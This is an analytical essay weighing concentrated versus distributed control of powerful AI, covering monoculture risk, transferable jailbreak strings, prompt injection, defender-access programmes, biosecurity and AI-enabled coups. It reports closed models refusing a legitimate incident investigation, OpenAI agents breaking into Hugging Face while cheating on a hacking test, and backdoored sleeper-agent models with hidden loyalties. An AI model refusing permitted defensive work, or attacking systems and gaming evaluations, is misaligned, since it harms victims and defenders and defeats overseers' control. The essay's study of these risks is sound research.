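The comparison with Windows goes back to *CyberInsecurity* (2003), in which Dan Geer and six other security specialists warned about Microsoft's dominance. They argued that because almost all the world's personal computers ran Windows, a program that exploited a single flaw in it could spread to most of them, just as one disease can destroy a whole harvest when farmers plant only one variety of a crop. They suggested that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in government or in any critical industry. The trade association that published the paper represented some of Microsoft's competitors, who stood to gain commercially from its message.

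In January 2003 the Slammer worm, which copied itself between computers running Microsoft's database software, infected most of the vulnerable ones within about ten minutes.

A comparable attack on AI might use prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page for an AI assistant to follow. If a thousand companies build assistants on the same model, wording that works on one assistant may work on all of them. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance each year of finding such wording for any given model. With one model, there is a 10% chance that all thousand products fail together, which averages to 100 failures a year. If the companies divide evenly among ten models with unrelated flaws, the average stays the same. But the chance that all thousand products fail in the same year drops to one in ten billion, while the chance that at least 100 fail rises from 10%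 to 65%.

Variety therefore protects society from everything failing at once, but makes smaller failures more frequent. That trade-off is good for banks or power companies if the country can cope with a tenth of them failing but not all of them, and bad when an attacker needs only one weak model. Someone who wants instructions for a bomb can try ten chatbots and use whichever answers, so each additional model gives him another chance.

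Different models may also share flaws, because developers use similar methods and training data. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Andy Zou and colleagues used open-weight models to find strings of text that overcame a chatbot's refusals, then tried those strings on closed models. The strings worked on GPT-3.5 in up to 88% of cases but on Claude 2 in only about 2%. Those models are now very old, but the experiment showed that having several developers does not guarantee that their models have different flaws, and that attackers can use open weights to search for flaws in closed models.

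The July letter compares open weights to open-source software, which outsiders can inspect and repair. This is an advantage, but openness does not by itself prevent a monoculture. OpenSSL, a free program that encrypts internet traffic, contained the Heartbleed flaw for about two years before researchers disclosed it in 2014. Anyone could read the code, yet hundreds of thousands of websites shared the flaw. If most companies adopted the same open-weight model, they would share its weaknesses too. Repairs might also be slower, since a company with a closed model can correct it for all customers at once, while every user of a downloaded model has to install a new version.

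### The theft of the NSA's hacking tools

In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers announced that it had hacking tools belonging to the US National Security Agency (NSA). In April 2017 it published one of them, EternalBlue, which broke into Windows computers through a flaw in their file-sharing software. Microsoft had released a fix a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. In May attackers used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted at least a third of England's NHS trusts. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for the attack.

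This case supports the critics. The NSA, one of the world's most secretive agencies, failed to protect a dangerous digital tool. The tool worked across the world because so many computers ran the same software. The NSA had also reportedly used the flaw behind the tool for about five years without telling Microsoft, so defenders had only a short time to prepare before the tool got out. In the break-even calculation, that secrecy would increase the damage from a breach.

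Even so, WannaCry does not show that more holders would have been safer. If ten agencies had kept copies of EternalBlue, thieves would have had ten places to steal it from. Telling Microsoft about the flaw years earlier would have been safer, because Microsoft could have fixed it and made the tool far less useful to everyone, including the NSA. A developer cannot make a stolen AI model harmless in this way, because after one flaw is fixed the thief can still use the model to look for others.

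Governments were mainly responsible for the worst attacks. In June 2017 Russian military hackers used EternalBlue in NotPetya, which a former White House official estimated had caused $10 billion of damage. Criminals used EternalBlue too, mostly for less dramatic purposes such as mining cryptocurrency on other people's computers. They didn't need the skill to steal it from the NSA, because the Shadow Brokers had published it. Similarly, a terrorist group that could never steal a frontier model could benefit if a more skilled thief put the weights online.

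The case is also little help in estimating how often organisations lose the secrets they hold, because the public knows about the tools the NSA lost but not about those it kept safe.

### What key escrow can teach

In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies would each hold half of it. With legal authorisation, the police could obtain both halves and decrypt the calls. Governments call this key escrow.

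*The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (1997), by eleven cryptographers, argued that a store of keys would give criminals and spies a new target, that corrupt employees could abuse it, and that the extra machinery would introduce new flaws. One of the eleven, Matt Blaze, had already found such a flaw in the Clipper chip in 1994. It let users, including the people the scheme was meant to catch, encrypt calls that the police could not decrypt.

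Clipper never caught on, so nobody learned whether thieves would have stolen its keys. A similar system failed in Greece. Vodafone Greece's telephone exchanges had built-in wiretapping functions for the authorities to use lawfully. In 2004 and 2005, intruders secretly switched them on and listened to about 100 phones, including the prime minister's.

Key escrow gave thieves something new to steal, because it put copies of secrets that millions of people had kept separately in one place. Centralising control of AI can instead reduce the number of targets, since going from ten holders of powerful models to one removes nine. The cryptographers' objection does apply to controls that add a central copy or a central switch. If a licensing authority kept a copy of every company's weights, a thief who broke in could steal them all. If chips contained a remote off switch, a hacker who seized it could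 shut down hospitals and power companies that relied on those chips. A licensing authority that only inspected the companies' security would avoid much of this danger.

### Open weights need no thief

In reply to the July letter, supporters of centralised control argue that if it is dangerous for criminals to steal a model's weights, it is hard to see why publishing them would be safer. RAND notes that securing particular copies of a model has no value once its developer has made it public. An attacker can then get the weights without a corrupt employee or months of hacking.

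In the break-even example, publication raises the chance that attackers get the weights from 18% to 100%. Concentration would then be the worse choice only if a breach at the sole holder did more than 20 times as much damage as publication. If there were only a 30% chance that one of the ten holders would publish during the year, in addition to their usual risk of theft, the threshold would be about 8.6 times.

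Theft can nevertheless do more harm than publication in one respect, because defenders may not know that attackers have the model. Symantec researchers found that a Chinese group had used versions of some NSA tools about a year before the Shadow Brokers published theirs. When a developer publishes weights, everyone knows when attackers gained access to them, and defenders can study and use the same model. But publication also gives the model to every attacker at once, including the least skilled, while a thief has reason not to share a stolen model, because it loses value once others have it and defenders start looking for it.

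The reply is therefore much stronger against open release than against having several closed developers. Ten companies can guard their weights as strictly as one project would, though there would be more places where something could go wrong. The reply also leaves the complaint about brittleness largely unanswered, because a government can restrict access to a model and still prepare for a leak. Hospitals can repair their software, and suppliers can check orders for dangerous biological material, without anybody publishing the weights. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that officials who trust in restriction will neglect this work. They could be right, but the neglect would be a political choice, not an unavoidable result of having few organisations hold the weights.

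## Whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers

Restricting a model could increase misuse even if nobody stole it, because defenders might have gained more from the model than attackers would. Much of the dispute therefore depends on the offence-defence balance. People who agree about how often models leak can still disagree about open weights, because they disagree about whether hospitals and software companies would make better use of a model than criminals would. The evidence suggests that the answer differs between hacking and biology, and that in hacking it depends on how quickly an organisation repairs its software.

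### When a restriction backfires

Suppose hackers carry out 100 successful attacks a year without a certain AI tool. With it, they would succeed three times as often against any system still vulnerable, but defenders could use the same tool to find and repair weaknesses. If everyone gets the tool and defenders repair 80% of the vulnerable systems, the number of successful attacks falls to 60. If they repair only half, it rises to 150. In this example, wide access reduces attacks only if defenders repair more than two-thirds of the vulnerable systems.

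If some attackers would evade a restriction, defenders need to make fewer repairs for wide access to lead to fewer attacks than the restriction would. Suppose the tool multiplies attackers' success by *u*, and a share *q* of attackers would obtain it despite the restriction, while defenders would go without. Wide access then leads to fewer attacks if defenders would use the tool to repair more than (1 − *q*)(1 − 1/*u*) of the vulnerable systems.

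| Share of attackers who get the tool anyway | Repairs needed if the tool triples attackers' success | Repairs needed if it multiplies their success by ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 90% |
| Half | 33% | 45% |
| 90% | 7% | 9% |

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor warn against training models to be useless at finding software flaws, because defenders would lose the help while determined attackers could train models of their own. They have something like the bottom row in mind, while supporters of nonproliferation usually assume something nearer the top row. Both can be right about the same model at different times, because an open-weight equivalent usually follows within months. A restriction that helps at first can therefore do harm later if defenders are still waiting for access.

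The calculation counts all attacks as equally harmful, so it is little help in judging a restriction that prevents one attack on a power grid but allows a hundred on small websites.

There is also no general answer to how *u* compares with the rate of repair. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) reviewed the literature on cyber conflict and collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. Defenders can examine their own source code and repair a flaw for all customers at once. Attackers choose when and where to strike, and they don't have to persuade a cautious employer to adopt a new tool.

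### The history of bug-finding tools

Programs that find software flaws automatically are the most encouraging precedent for wide access. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and records which ones make it crash, since a crash often points to a flaw. A symbolic execution engine uses mathematics to work out which inputs would make the program run each part of its code. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that such tools have for years found flaws on a scale no human could match, and that anyone could download them. Yet they became mainly defensive tools. Defenders paid for most of their development and could use them better because they had deeper access to the systems they were testing.

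Google has run a free fuzzing service, OSS-Fuzz, for important open-source projects since 2016, as the Atlantic Council notes. By Google's count, it had helped developers fix more than 13,000 security flaws by May 2025. Google added language models to the service after its launch, and in 2024 they helped it find a flaw in OpenSSL that had probably been there for two decades.

However, a fuzzer only finds crashes. A hacker still has to work out whether a crash would allow a break-in, and then write the code to carry it out. Tools for breaking in have a less reassuring history. The NotPetya attack used Mimikatz, a free program that a French programmer wrote to expose a weakness in how Windows handles passwords. Cobalt Strike, which imitates an intruder so that companies can test their defences, is sold only to vetted customers, but ransomware gangs have used pirated copies for years. Current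 AI models can both find flaws and exploit them, so the history of break-in tools is as relevant as that of fuzzers.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that earlier transitions were painful. In the internet's early years, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines, and worms caused billions of dollars of damage before browsers, operating systems and repair practices improved. They think AI could upset the balance between attackers and defenders again, with schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies most at risk.

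### Discovery is now faster than repair

In November 2026 Microsoft released fixes for nearly 1,100 flaws in a single day, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). That brought its total for the year to more than 5,100, compared with an average of about 100 a month in 2025. Hackaday reported in October that Microsoft attributes the increase to bug-hunting with language models. Defenders are evidently finding far more flaws than before, but customers still have to install each fix before attackers learn from it how to exploit the flaw. Google and its security subsidiary Mandiant have found at least one criminal or state operation that no longer needs a human to turn a new fix into a working attack, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026).

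Wide access to bug-finding models can therefore protect one organisation and endanger another, depending on how quickly each installs fixes. A bank that installs them within a day benefits when somebody finds a flaw, but a school that takes three months still has the flaw during that time, and more people know about it.

Such a school does not have to treat every flaw as urgent. Of roughly 95,000 flaws catalogued in 2026 by mid-November, only about 200 were on the US government's list of flaws attackers are known to have used. Installing the fixes for those first would be manageable, though it would not protect anyone from being among the first victims of a new attack. Small organisations also depend on public bodies to explain which flaws matter. Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026) reports that the US standards agency NIST added details such as severity to more than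 42,000 entries in its database in 2025, but said in 2026 that it could no longer keep up and would concentrate on the most important ones.

An organisation that fixes most of its weaknesses may still be exposed. If a hacker knows ten ways into a network, and there is an independent 90% chance that the owner has closed each one, the chance that at least one remains open is 65%. At 99%, it is still almost 10%. Good security therefore includes measures that limit what an intruder can do once inside.

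Attackers can also get in without exploiting a software flaw. In 2024 criminals broke into Change Healthcare, which processes payments for American hospitals and pharmacies, by using a stolen password on a system that did not require a second proof of identity. Many hospitals went without payments for weeks. A better bug-finding model would not have prevented this, and Change Healthcare's owner, UnitedHealth, is one of the largest companies in the country and could have afforded the second check.

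Repairs also protect people only to the extent that defenders find the same flaws as attackers. In 2017 RAND researchers studied a collection of secret flaws and found that outsiders had discovered only about 5.7% of them within a year. If that were still typical, defenders could repair thousands of flaws and leave most of an attacker's collection intact. AI may be increasing the overlap, since both sides now search with similar models. The developers of OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to remote computers, have seen several cases in which another researcher independently found a flaw that AI tools had already found. A larger overlap makes each repair more valuable, but also makes leaving a known flaw unrepaired more dangerous.

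### How Hugging Face investigated an attack

Defenders need AI to detect and investigate attacks as well as to find flaws. In July 2026 Hugging Face discovered an intruder in part of its internal network. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how its AI-assisted monitoring raised the alarm and how AI agents then reconstructed the intruder's actions from a log of more than 17,000 events. The agents worked out which passwords and keys the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoys. The company says this analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

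Hugging Face's security team first tried leading closed models, which Fortune (2026) later identified as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The team had to submit large numbers of real attack commands, and the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team switched to the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and ran it on the company's own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company.

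At the time, Hugging Face did not know whether the attacker was using a closed or an open model. OpenAI then announced that the attackers were its own AI agents, which had been trying to cheat on a test of hacking ability. By the time OpenAI made contact, Hugging Face had stopped the activity and begun its investigation. Sherman (2026) observes in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that a Chinese model helped defend an American company from an attack by an American model.

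The incident shows a closed developer failing to control its most capable systems, although it was not misuse by hackers. It also shows that safeguards meant to stop attackers can obstruct a victim. The refusals delayed the investigation, but Hugging Face does not say that they let the intruder get any further, so the harm they did is harder to establish. Hugging Face has engineers and hardware that most victims lack, and its business depends on open models. A small hospital under attack could not easily have set up GLM-5.2.

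Hugging Face said explicitly that the incident was no argument against safeguards on closed models. It advised defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an attack, which open weights allow. Closed developers could also approve defenders in advance, so that investigators face fewer safeguards when an attack begins.

### Giving chosen defenders a head start

Both leading American developers have tried the second approach. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, its programme for sharing Mythos Preview with defenders, in April 2026. The named partners included Apple, Amazon, Cisco and Microsoft, and Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations.

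Giving some defenders a head start can work better than either general release or a complete restriction. Suppose a quarter of attackers obtain the tool that triples their success, despite restrictions. If defenders have no access, there are 150 successful attacks a year. If selected defenders use it to repair half of the vulnerable systems, there are 75. General release would do better only if it led to repairs on more than 75% of those systems. The result depends on how much of the world's software the selected defenders maintain and how quickly they repair it.

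Some obvious defenders did not have access to Mythos Preview at first. CISA, America's civilian cyber defence agency, which helps protect banks and power plants, did not have it in April even though other parts of the government were using it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). JPMorgan Chase was the only bank in the initial group, according to S&P Global, and GARP (2026) reported that a vice chair of the Federal Reserve said banks of all sizes were worried about access. The EU's cybersecurity agency got access only in June, after weeks of European concern, according to CPO Magazine. A commentary from the think tank CEPA attributes Europe's initial exclusion partly to European regulation and partly to Washington's declining trust in its allies, neither of which concerns how well European defenders would have used the model.

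Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the programme's expansion to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. A repair by a major supplier reaches all its customers, so two hundred organisations can protect a much larger number of people. Anthropic estimated that, for each of most of the new partners, a serious attack on its code could affect more than 100 million people. It also wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need access to the most advanced tools, so even the enlarged programme included well under 1% of them.

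Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated as serious. The internet company Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Anthropic was meanwhile scanning open-source software itself, and Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for this work. The totals as of 2 November were as follows.

| Stage | Number of flaws |
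|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Repaired, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore repaired about 12% of the flaws Anthropic reported, though the true share may be lower. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, could find only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. Maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it, which could explain part of the difference, but nobody has fully reconciled the two figures.

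Many reports were also less important than they first appeared. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) calculated in September that, of the flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers 51.3%. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer program curl, received 45 reports. Of the first 34 he examined, 19 were not security flaws and six were real but minor.

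Defenders are mostly short of people. Volunteers maintain much of the open-source software that companies rely on, and by May some had asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. Companies that own the code they scan can move much faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a scanning product for businesses, customers used it with Opus 4.7, which was already generally available, to repair more than 2,100 flaws. Many defenders might therefore gain more from extra engineers than from access to the most capable model.

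The security expert Bruce Schneier doubts that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he also objects that Anthropic withholds the details outsiders need to check its results. Anthropic has a good reason to keep flaws secret until they are fixed, but this secrecy means that the company running the programme is also the main source of evidence that it works.

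OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two levels of access to its equivalent programme, Daybreak. Daybreak Blue lets approved defenders use general models with fewer safeguards, for work such as investigating an intrusion. Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for security research, including GPT-5.6-Cyber. Applicants must prove their identity, accept monitoring and give legal undertakings about how they will use the models. Individuals must also log in with a physical security key.

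On OpenAI's own test of advanced requests, such as writing code to get around a login, GPT-5.6-Cyber complied 95% of the time, while the general model with Blue access complied 2% of the time. The test focused on the requests most useful to attackers, so the 2% figure does not mean that Blue users are refused ordinary defensive help. However, many defenders had been running into refusals from all the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

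OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws that together defeated some of the protections in Google's Chrome browser, and Google issued a fix. OpenAI also found more than 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system and was still helping to repair them in August. As with Anthropic's results, discovery is well ahead of repair.

Admitting more defenders also gives more people a chance to leak or abuse their access, as the unauthorised use of Mythos Preview showed. Both companies have looked for ways to share the benefit without giving access to the model itself. According to SecurityWeek, Claude Security has used the newer Mythos 5 since August to scan customers' code and list flaws with suggested fixes, without customers dealing with the model directly. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes building its models into security products that companies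 already buy. A hospital with no security researchers is more likely to benefit from such a product than from a model it could download. An attacker could still try to submit someone else's code as his own, so the companies have to check who owns the code they scan.

### Why biology is different

Biological defences take far longer to deliver than software updates, even when they are designed quickly. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but the United States did not authorise it until December. Nearly all the time went on testing and manufacturing, so giving every doctor a better AI model would have saved very little of it.

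Attackers also face practical obstacles, like those that stopped most of the novices in the Boston trial. Biology may therefore be safer than hacking at present, but the case for wide access is weaker in biology. If AI removes some of the attackers' obstacles, defenders cannot make up for it by using the same model, because they are held back mostly by the need for factories, clinical trials and money.

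Narayanan and Kapoor want to put defences at the later steps of a biological attack instead. An important step is the purchase of synthetic DNA. Companies make DNA to order, and many screen each order by comparing it with a database of dangerous sequences and checking who the customer is. Screening works whether the customer got his ideas from a model, a textbook or a colleague, but it protects people only if nearly every supplier does it well. In 2023 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. In 2024 the US government told researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screen, but the rule does not cover private buyers. President Trump ordered a revision of the rule in 2025.

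In 2025 a team led by Microsoft scientists reported in the journal *Science* that AI protein-design tools could rework known toxins so that screening software often missed them. The team told the software's makers privately before publishing, and after an update the software caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. This resembles Project Glasswing more than a general release, because only a few specialists needed the tools and everybody benefited from the fix. The researchers restricted access to the designs because the public would have gained nothing from having them.

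Other protections don't need AI. Better ventilation, air filters and ultraviolet lamps can remove an airborne germ from a room even if nobody has identified it. Stockpiled masks can protect nurses and power-station workers while others develop a vaccine. These measures would also reduce ordinary illness, so they are worth considering even if terrorists never use a biological weapon.

### Two programmes for building defences

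Narayanan and Kapoor divide their proposals for resilience into four groups:

- protecting institutions that help a society cope with any shock, such as a free press;
- improving governments' ability to act, for example by hiring technical experts and requiring developers to disclose more about their systems;
- direct defences, such as early-warning systems, legal protection for researchers, and incentives for software companies to use AI to find their own flaws;
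- spreading AI more widely, through competition, open-weight models and a variety of regulators.

They consider the first three groups worthwhile whatever AI turns out to be like. They are more cautious about the last, because it could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and want governments to be ready to reverse it. Someone can therefore oppose publishing the weights of the most capable models and still support most of the programme, such as paying experts to test a hospital's defences, which does not require giving criminals anything.

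Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a related idea called defensive acceleration, or d/acc, in his essay *My Techno-Optimism* (2023). The "d" also stands for decentralisation and democracy. Buterin wants people to speed up work on technologies that make attacks harder without giving anyone the power to decide who counts as an attacker. An air filter, for example, protects everyone in a room without a licensing office that has to judge each applicant and might do so unfairly. His other examples include more secure software, early detection of epidemics, and ways for people to prove facts about themselves online without revealing who they are.

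Bostrom would combine protective technologies with intensive surveillance, whereas Buterin chooses his partly to make surveillance unnecessary. The difficulty is that most of the argument is about tools that are useful to both attackers and defenders, such as a model that finds flaws in Chrome, rather than clearly defensive ones, such as air filters. Buterin has accepted that defences might not be ready in time, and in a 2025 follow-up he discussed a temporary worldwide cut in the computing power available for AI as a last resort.

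### Who pays for the defences

The strongest objection to both programmes is that governments have known about many of these weaknesses for years and have not paid to repair them. When the US Federal Communications Commission offered schools and libraries $200 million for cybersecurity in 2024, they applied for $3.7 billion. In 2021 President Biden proposed a pandemic defence plan of about $65 billion, but Congress never provided most of the money. In August 2025 the US health department cancelled almost $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines, the type that was quickest to design against Covid-19.

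AI companies have also paid for some defences, though on a smaller scale. According to the Atlantic Council, seven of them and their partners gave $12.5 million in March 2026 to help open-source maintainers handle the flood of reports. Anthropic added a $35 million fund in August, but SecurityWeek reports that it consists of credits for using Claude. Salaries would be more useful to maintainers who already have more reports than they can read.

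Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the American government's record on resilience is poor. Resilience requires Congress to provide money and many agencies to cooperate, and its benefits are hard to see because they are attacks that fail. Restricting an AI company takes only a decision by the executive branch, and the company bears most of the burden. They still prefer resilience, and warn that a government that neglects it will later resort to harsher, less effective restrictions.

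Their preference is easier to defend for software than for biology. Software companies have a commercial reason to repair their own products, and the number of fixes in 2026 shows that many are doing so without waiting for Congress. Pandemic defences have no comparable market before a pandemic. Where defenders lack the money or staff to act on a model's findings, they may make repairs too slowly for wide access to do more good than harm. A government that wanted to release powerful models widely and rely on resilience would have to fund those defenders before the release, because a published model cannot be withdrawn.

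## Misuse by the controllers, and ways to divide control

Keeping powerful AI away from terrorists and hackers still leaves someone in control of it. A president, general or chief executive who controls the most capable models could use them to take power illegally, or to stay in office after losing an election. Concentrating control may therefore reduce misuse by people who are denied access while making misuse by the controllers easier.

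### How AI could help a few people seize power

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar ask how a small group could use AI to take over a country, even an established democracy. They consider elected leaders who free themselves from legal limits, and officers or company heads who overthrow a government.

Even a dictator relies on soldiers to fire, officials to process arrests and engineers to keep the power on, and any of them can refuse. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Members still got into the building and voted within hours to lift the decree. The Constitutional Court later partly credited this to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly. The members would have had less chance against drones that followed every order from the president.

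Suppose a coup needs ten commanders to comply, and each has an 80% chance of doing so. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten comply is about 11%. If AI systems that obey the plotter replace eight of them, the chance rises to 64%. Real commanders watch one another, so their decisions are not independent, but a plotter still gains each time he needs one fewer person's consent.

No army could do without most of its soldiers in 2026, so this danger lies mainly in the future. AI could also make a coup harder. Developers could train military systems to refuse unlawful orders, as Davidson and his co-authors recommend, and such systems might refuse more reliably than a frightened conscript. However, someone who controls the training could leave this safeguard out or remove it later.

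The head of an AI company might secretly have a model trained to behave normally until it received a certain signal, and to serve him from then on. If the army and several ministries bought products built on that model, he would have a system under his hidden control in each. Developers increasingly use AI to build AI, so the model might pass its loyalty on to its successors without any other employee knowing.

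Laboratory experiments suggest that such a loyalty is possible and hard to remove. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023, and to insert flaws when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model with a concealed objective, and three found it. The team that failed was the only one without access to the model's weights and training data, which suggests that an outsider who can only send questions to a model would struggle to find a hidden loyalty. The models in both experiments are now old, and neither experiment shows how well a determined plotter could hide a loyalty today.

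The third danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* is that a few people keep the strongest models for themselves, especially models that can plan strategy, break into computer networks or design weapons. If AI comes to do most of the research that improves AI, a project that is a few months ahead might rapidly extend its lead. A handful of people could then have the equivalent of an enormous expert staff working on a secret plan. Closed developers led open ones by several months in 2026 without coming near the power to overthrow a government, so a lead becomes dangerous in this way only when models can do far more than they can now.

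### What rivals can and cannot see

In their Forethought note on a single Western AGI project, Davidson and Hadshar argue that merging the developers would make a coup easier. A merger would remove the rivals best able to expose a hidden loyalty. The project could also keep its best models to itself, because no competitor would pressure it to sell them. And it would probably work more closely with the government, because a president can be more deeply involved in one project than in five.

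Davidson and Hadshar's best guess is that a single project would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. They call this guess very uncertain and their note rough research. They have not modelled how the danger of concentrated power compares with the danger of world-ending technologies spreading, and they accept that this could change their conclusion. They also think the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement, one project or several, matters more than the number of projects.

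Rivals are an imperfect check on a company. They can test its public products and hire its former staff, but they cannot examine a model it uses only internally. Customers and independent researchers have no access to such a model either, so they cannot notice odd behaviour or look for flaws. The model is also likely to be the company's most capable, since developers have a new model for some time before they sell it. A plotter would have good reason to act during that period. Rules that apply only when a company releases a model would therefore not cover its most dangerous use, even in an industry with many competitors.

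### Why one bad holder might be better than many

Supporters of concentrated control can accept all of this and still prefer it to distributed control. Suppose AI makes it cheap to create a pathogen that could kill hundreds of millions of people, and no defence is ready. If 1,000 groups have the means and each has a one in 1,000 chance of using it in a given year, the chance of at least one attack that year is about 63%. A single ruler with the same technology, even a cruel one, has reasons not to release the pathogen, because it might kill him and he needs living subjects. Most people would survive his rule, and they or their descendants might eventually be free.

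Deterrence would give little protection if many groups controlled powerful AI. During the Cold War, each superpower could see where a missile came from and threaten to fire back. Investigators might never learn who had released a pathogen, and finding out would become harder as more groups became able to make one. Threats of retaliation would also fail to stop some attackers, because they have no territory or population to lose or because they want to die. More groups would also mean far more possible conflicts, since two groups form only one pair that might fight, while 1,000 form almost half a million.

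If destruction became that easy, this would be a powerful argument. So far the evidence supports it only in part, since no known biological attack has resulted from AI assistance. A ruler with a monopoly on AI would also have nobody to deter him. The United States is the only country to have used nuclear weapons in war, and it did so in 1945, when no other country had them. One case proves little, and the United States did not use them again during the remaining four years of its monopoly. But a tyrant with sole control of AI-designed weapons would not have to use them often to make everybody obey.

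The argument also supports having far fewer than a thousand holders much more strongly than it supports having only one. At the same rate of one in 1,000 per holder, the yearly chance of an attack is about 63% with a thousand holders, 1% with ten and 0.1% with one. Going from a thousand holders to ten therefore cuts the risk by about 62 percentage points. Going from ten to one cuts it by less than one more point and leaves the remaining holder with no rivals.

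### Weighing an attack against a dictatorship

Governments have killed far more people than terrorists have. The University of Maryland's Global Terrorism Database records well under a million deaths from terrorism since 1970. In *Death by Government* (1994), the political scientist R. J. Rummel estimated that governments killed about 170 million people outside battle between 1900 and 1987. Many scholars think his figure is too high, but even a tenth of it would far exceed the terrorists' total. However, past terrorists had no easy way to kill millions, and past rulers relied on armies that could refuse orders, so this history may be a poor guide to either danger.

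Reversibility is harder to compare. Deaths are permanent, but a society can recover even from huge losses. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people, and the population took roughly two centuries to recover. If an attack killed everyone, there would be no recovery. Dictatorships have usually ended because the ruler died, his allies turned on him or his troops refused to shoot. AI could make some of those endings less likely. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI could preserve and enforce a set of values for far longer than any human institution has lasted. A 20-year dictatorship is probably a lesser disaster than an attack that kills hundreds of millions, but a dictatorship that never ends might be a greater one.

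The table below uses invented probabilities to show how these judgements affect the choice. Each of the last three columns gives an expected harm, calculated by multiplying the worse outcome's probability by how many times worse it is, then adding the other outcome's probability.

| Arrangement | Attack within ten years | Seizure of power within ten years | Harm if both are equally bad | Harm if an attack is 10 times worse | Harm if a seizure is 20 times worse |
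|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | 20% | 1% | 21 | 201 | 40 |
| Ten guarded companies | 3% | 2% | 5 | 32 | 43 |
| One project | 2% | 6% | 8 | 26 | 122 |

With these numbers, one project is best only for someone who thinks an attack would be more than four times as bad as a seizure of power. Publishing the weights is best only for someone who thinks a seizure would be more than 17 times as bad as an attack, perhaps because they expect the dictatorship to be permanent. Ten guarded companies are best for everyone in between.

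Different probabilities would move those limits. Someone who thinks biological weapons will soon be easy to make would raise the figures for attacks, especially in the top row. Someone who has lived under a dictatorship might raise the figure for a seizure by a single project. Each danger can also make the other more likely, since voters might accept emergency rule after a terrible attack, and the losers of a failed coup might release their weapons or models. But the comparison depends especially on how well people could restrain one powerful project. If good design cut its chance of seizing power from 6% to 3%, a single project would be better than ten companies for anyone who thought an attack even slightly worse than a seizure. Any such design has to work even when the project's controller no longer wants to follow it.

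### Several projects under strong security rules

Davidson and Hadshar doubt that security requires a merger. They argue in their Forethought note that companies would have an enormous financial incentive to meet whatever security standards the government set.

They suggest further rules to stop the leading company from getting too far ahead. It might have to offer cheap access to models close to its best. It might also have to sell its competitors the weights of any model trained with a tenth as much effective computing as its best one. Effective computing counts better methods as well as more hardware. Outside overseers would look at how the company used its models internally. Selling weights would create more copies that could be stolen, so this rule would give up some protection against terrorists to gain protection against the leading company.

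While the companies are roughly equal, none can safely ignore the rules. The government could punish one company and still buy AI from the others, and a competitor's engineers could check a suspicious claim. These restraints weaken as one company pulls ahead. The leader could understate how much computing its best model had used, so that its competitors would be entitled only to older models. If it became powerful enough to defy the government, the rule on selling weights could not be enforced. The rules therefore have to take effect before any company has a decisive lead.

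Having several AI companies also gives some protection against a president who wants to misuse AI. He would have to win over or threaten each of them, and any one could go to court or to the press. The protection is weaker if a single official can withdraw every company's licence.

### One project with competing sellers or many owners

Even if a country chose a single project, competing companies could adapt and sell its models, giving outsiders AI nearly as capable as the project's own. Davidson and Hadshar think this would disperse power less reliably than having several projects. Companies with competitors sell good models because they would lose money otherwise, whereas a monopoly would share its models only because a policy required it to, and somebody could reverse that policy.

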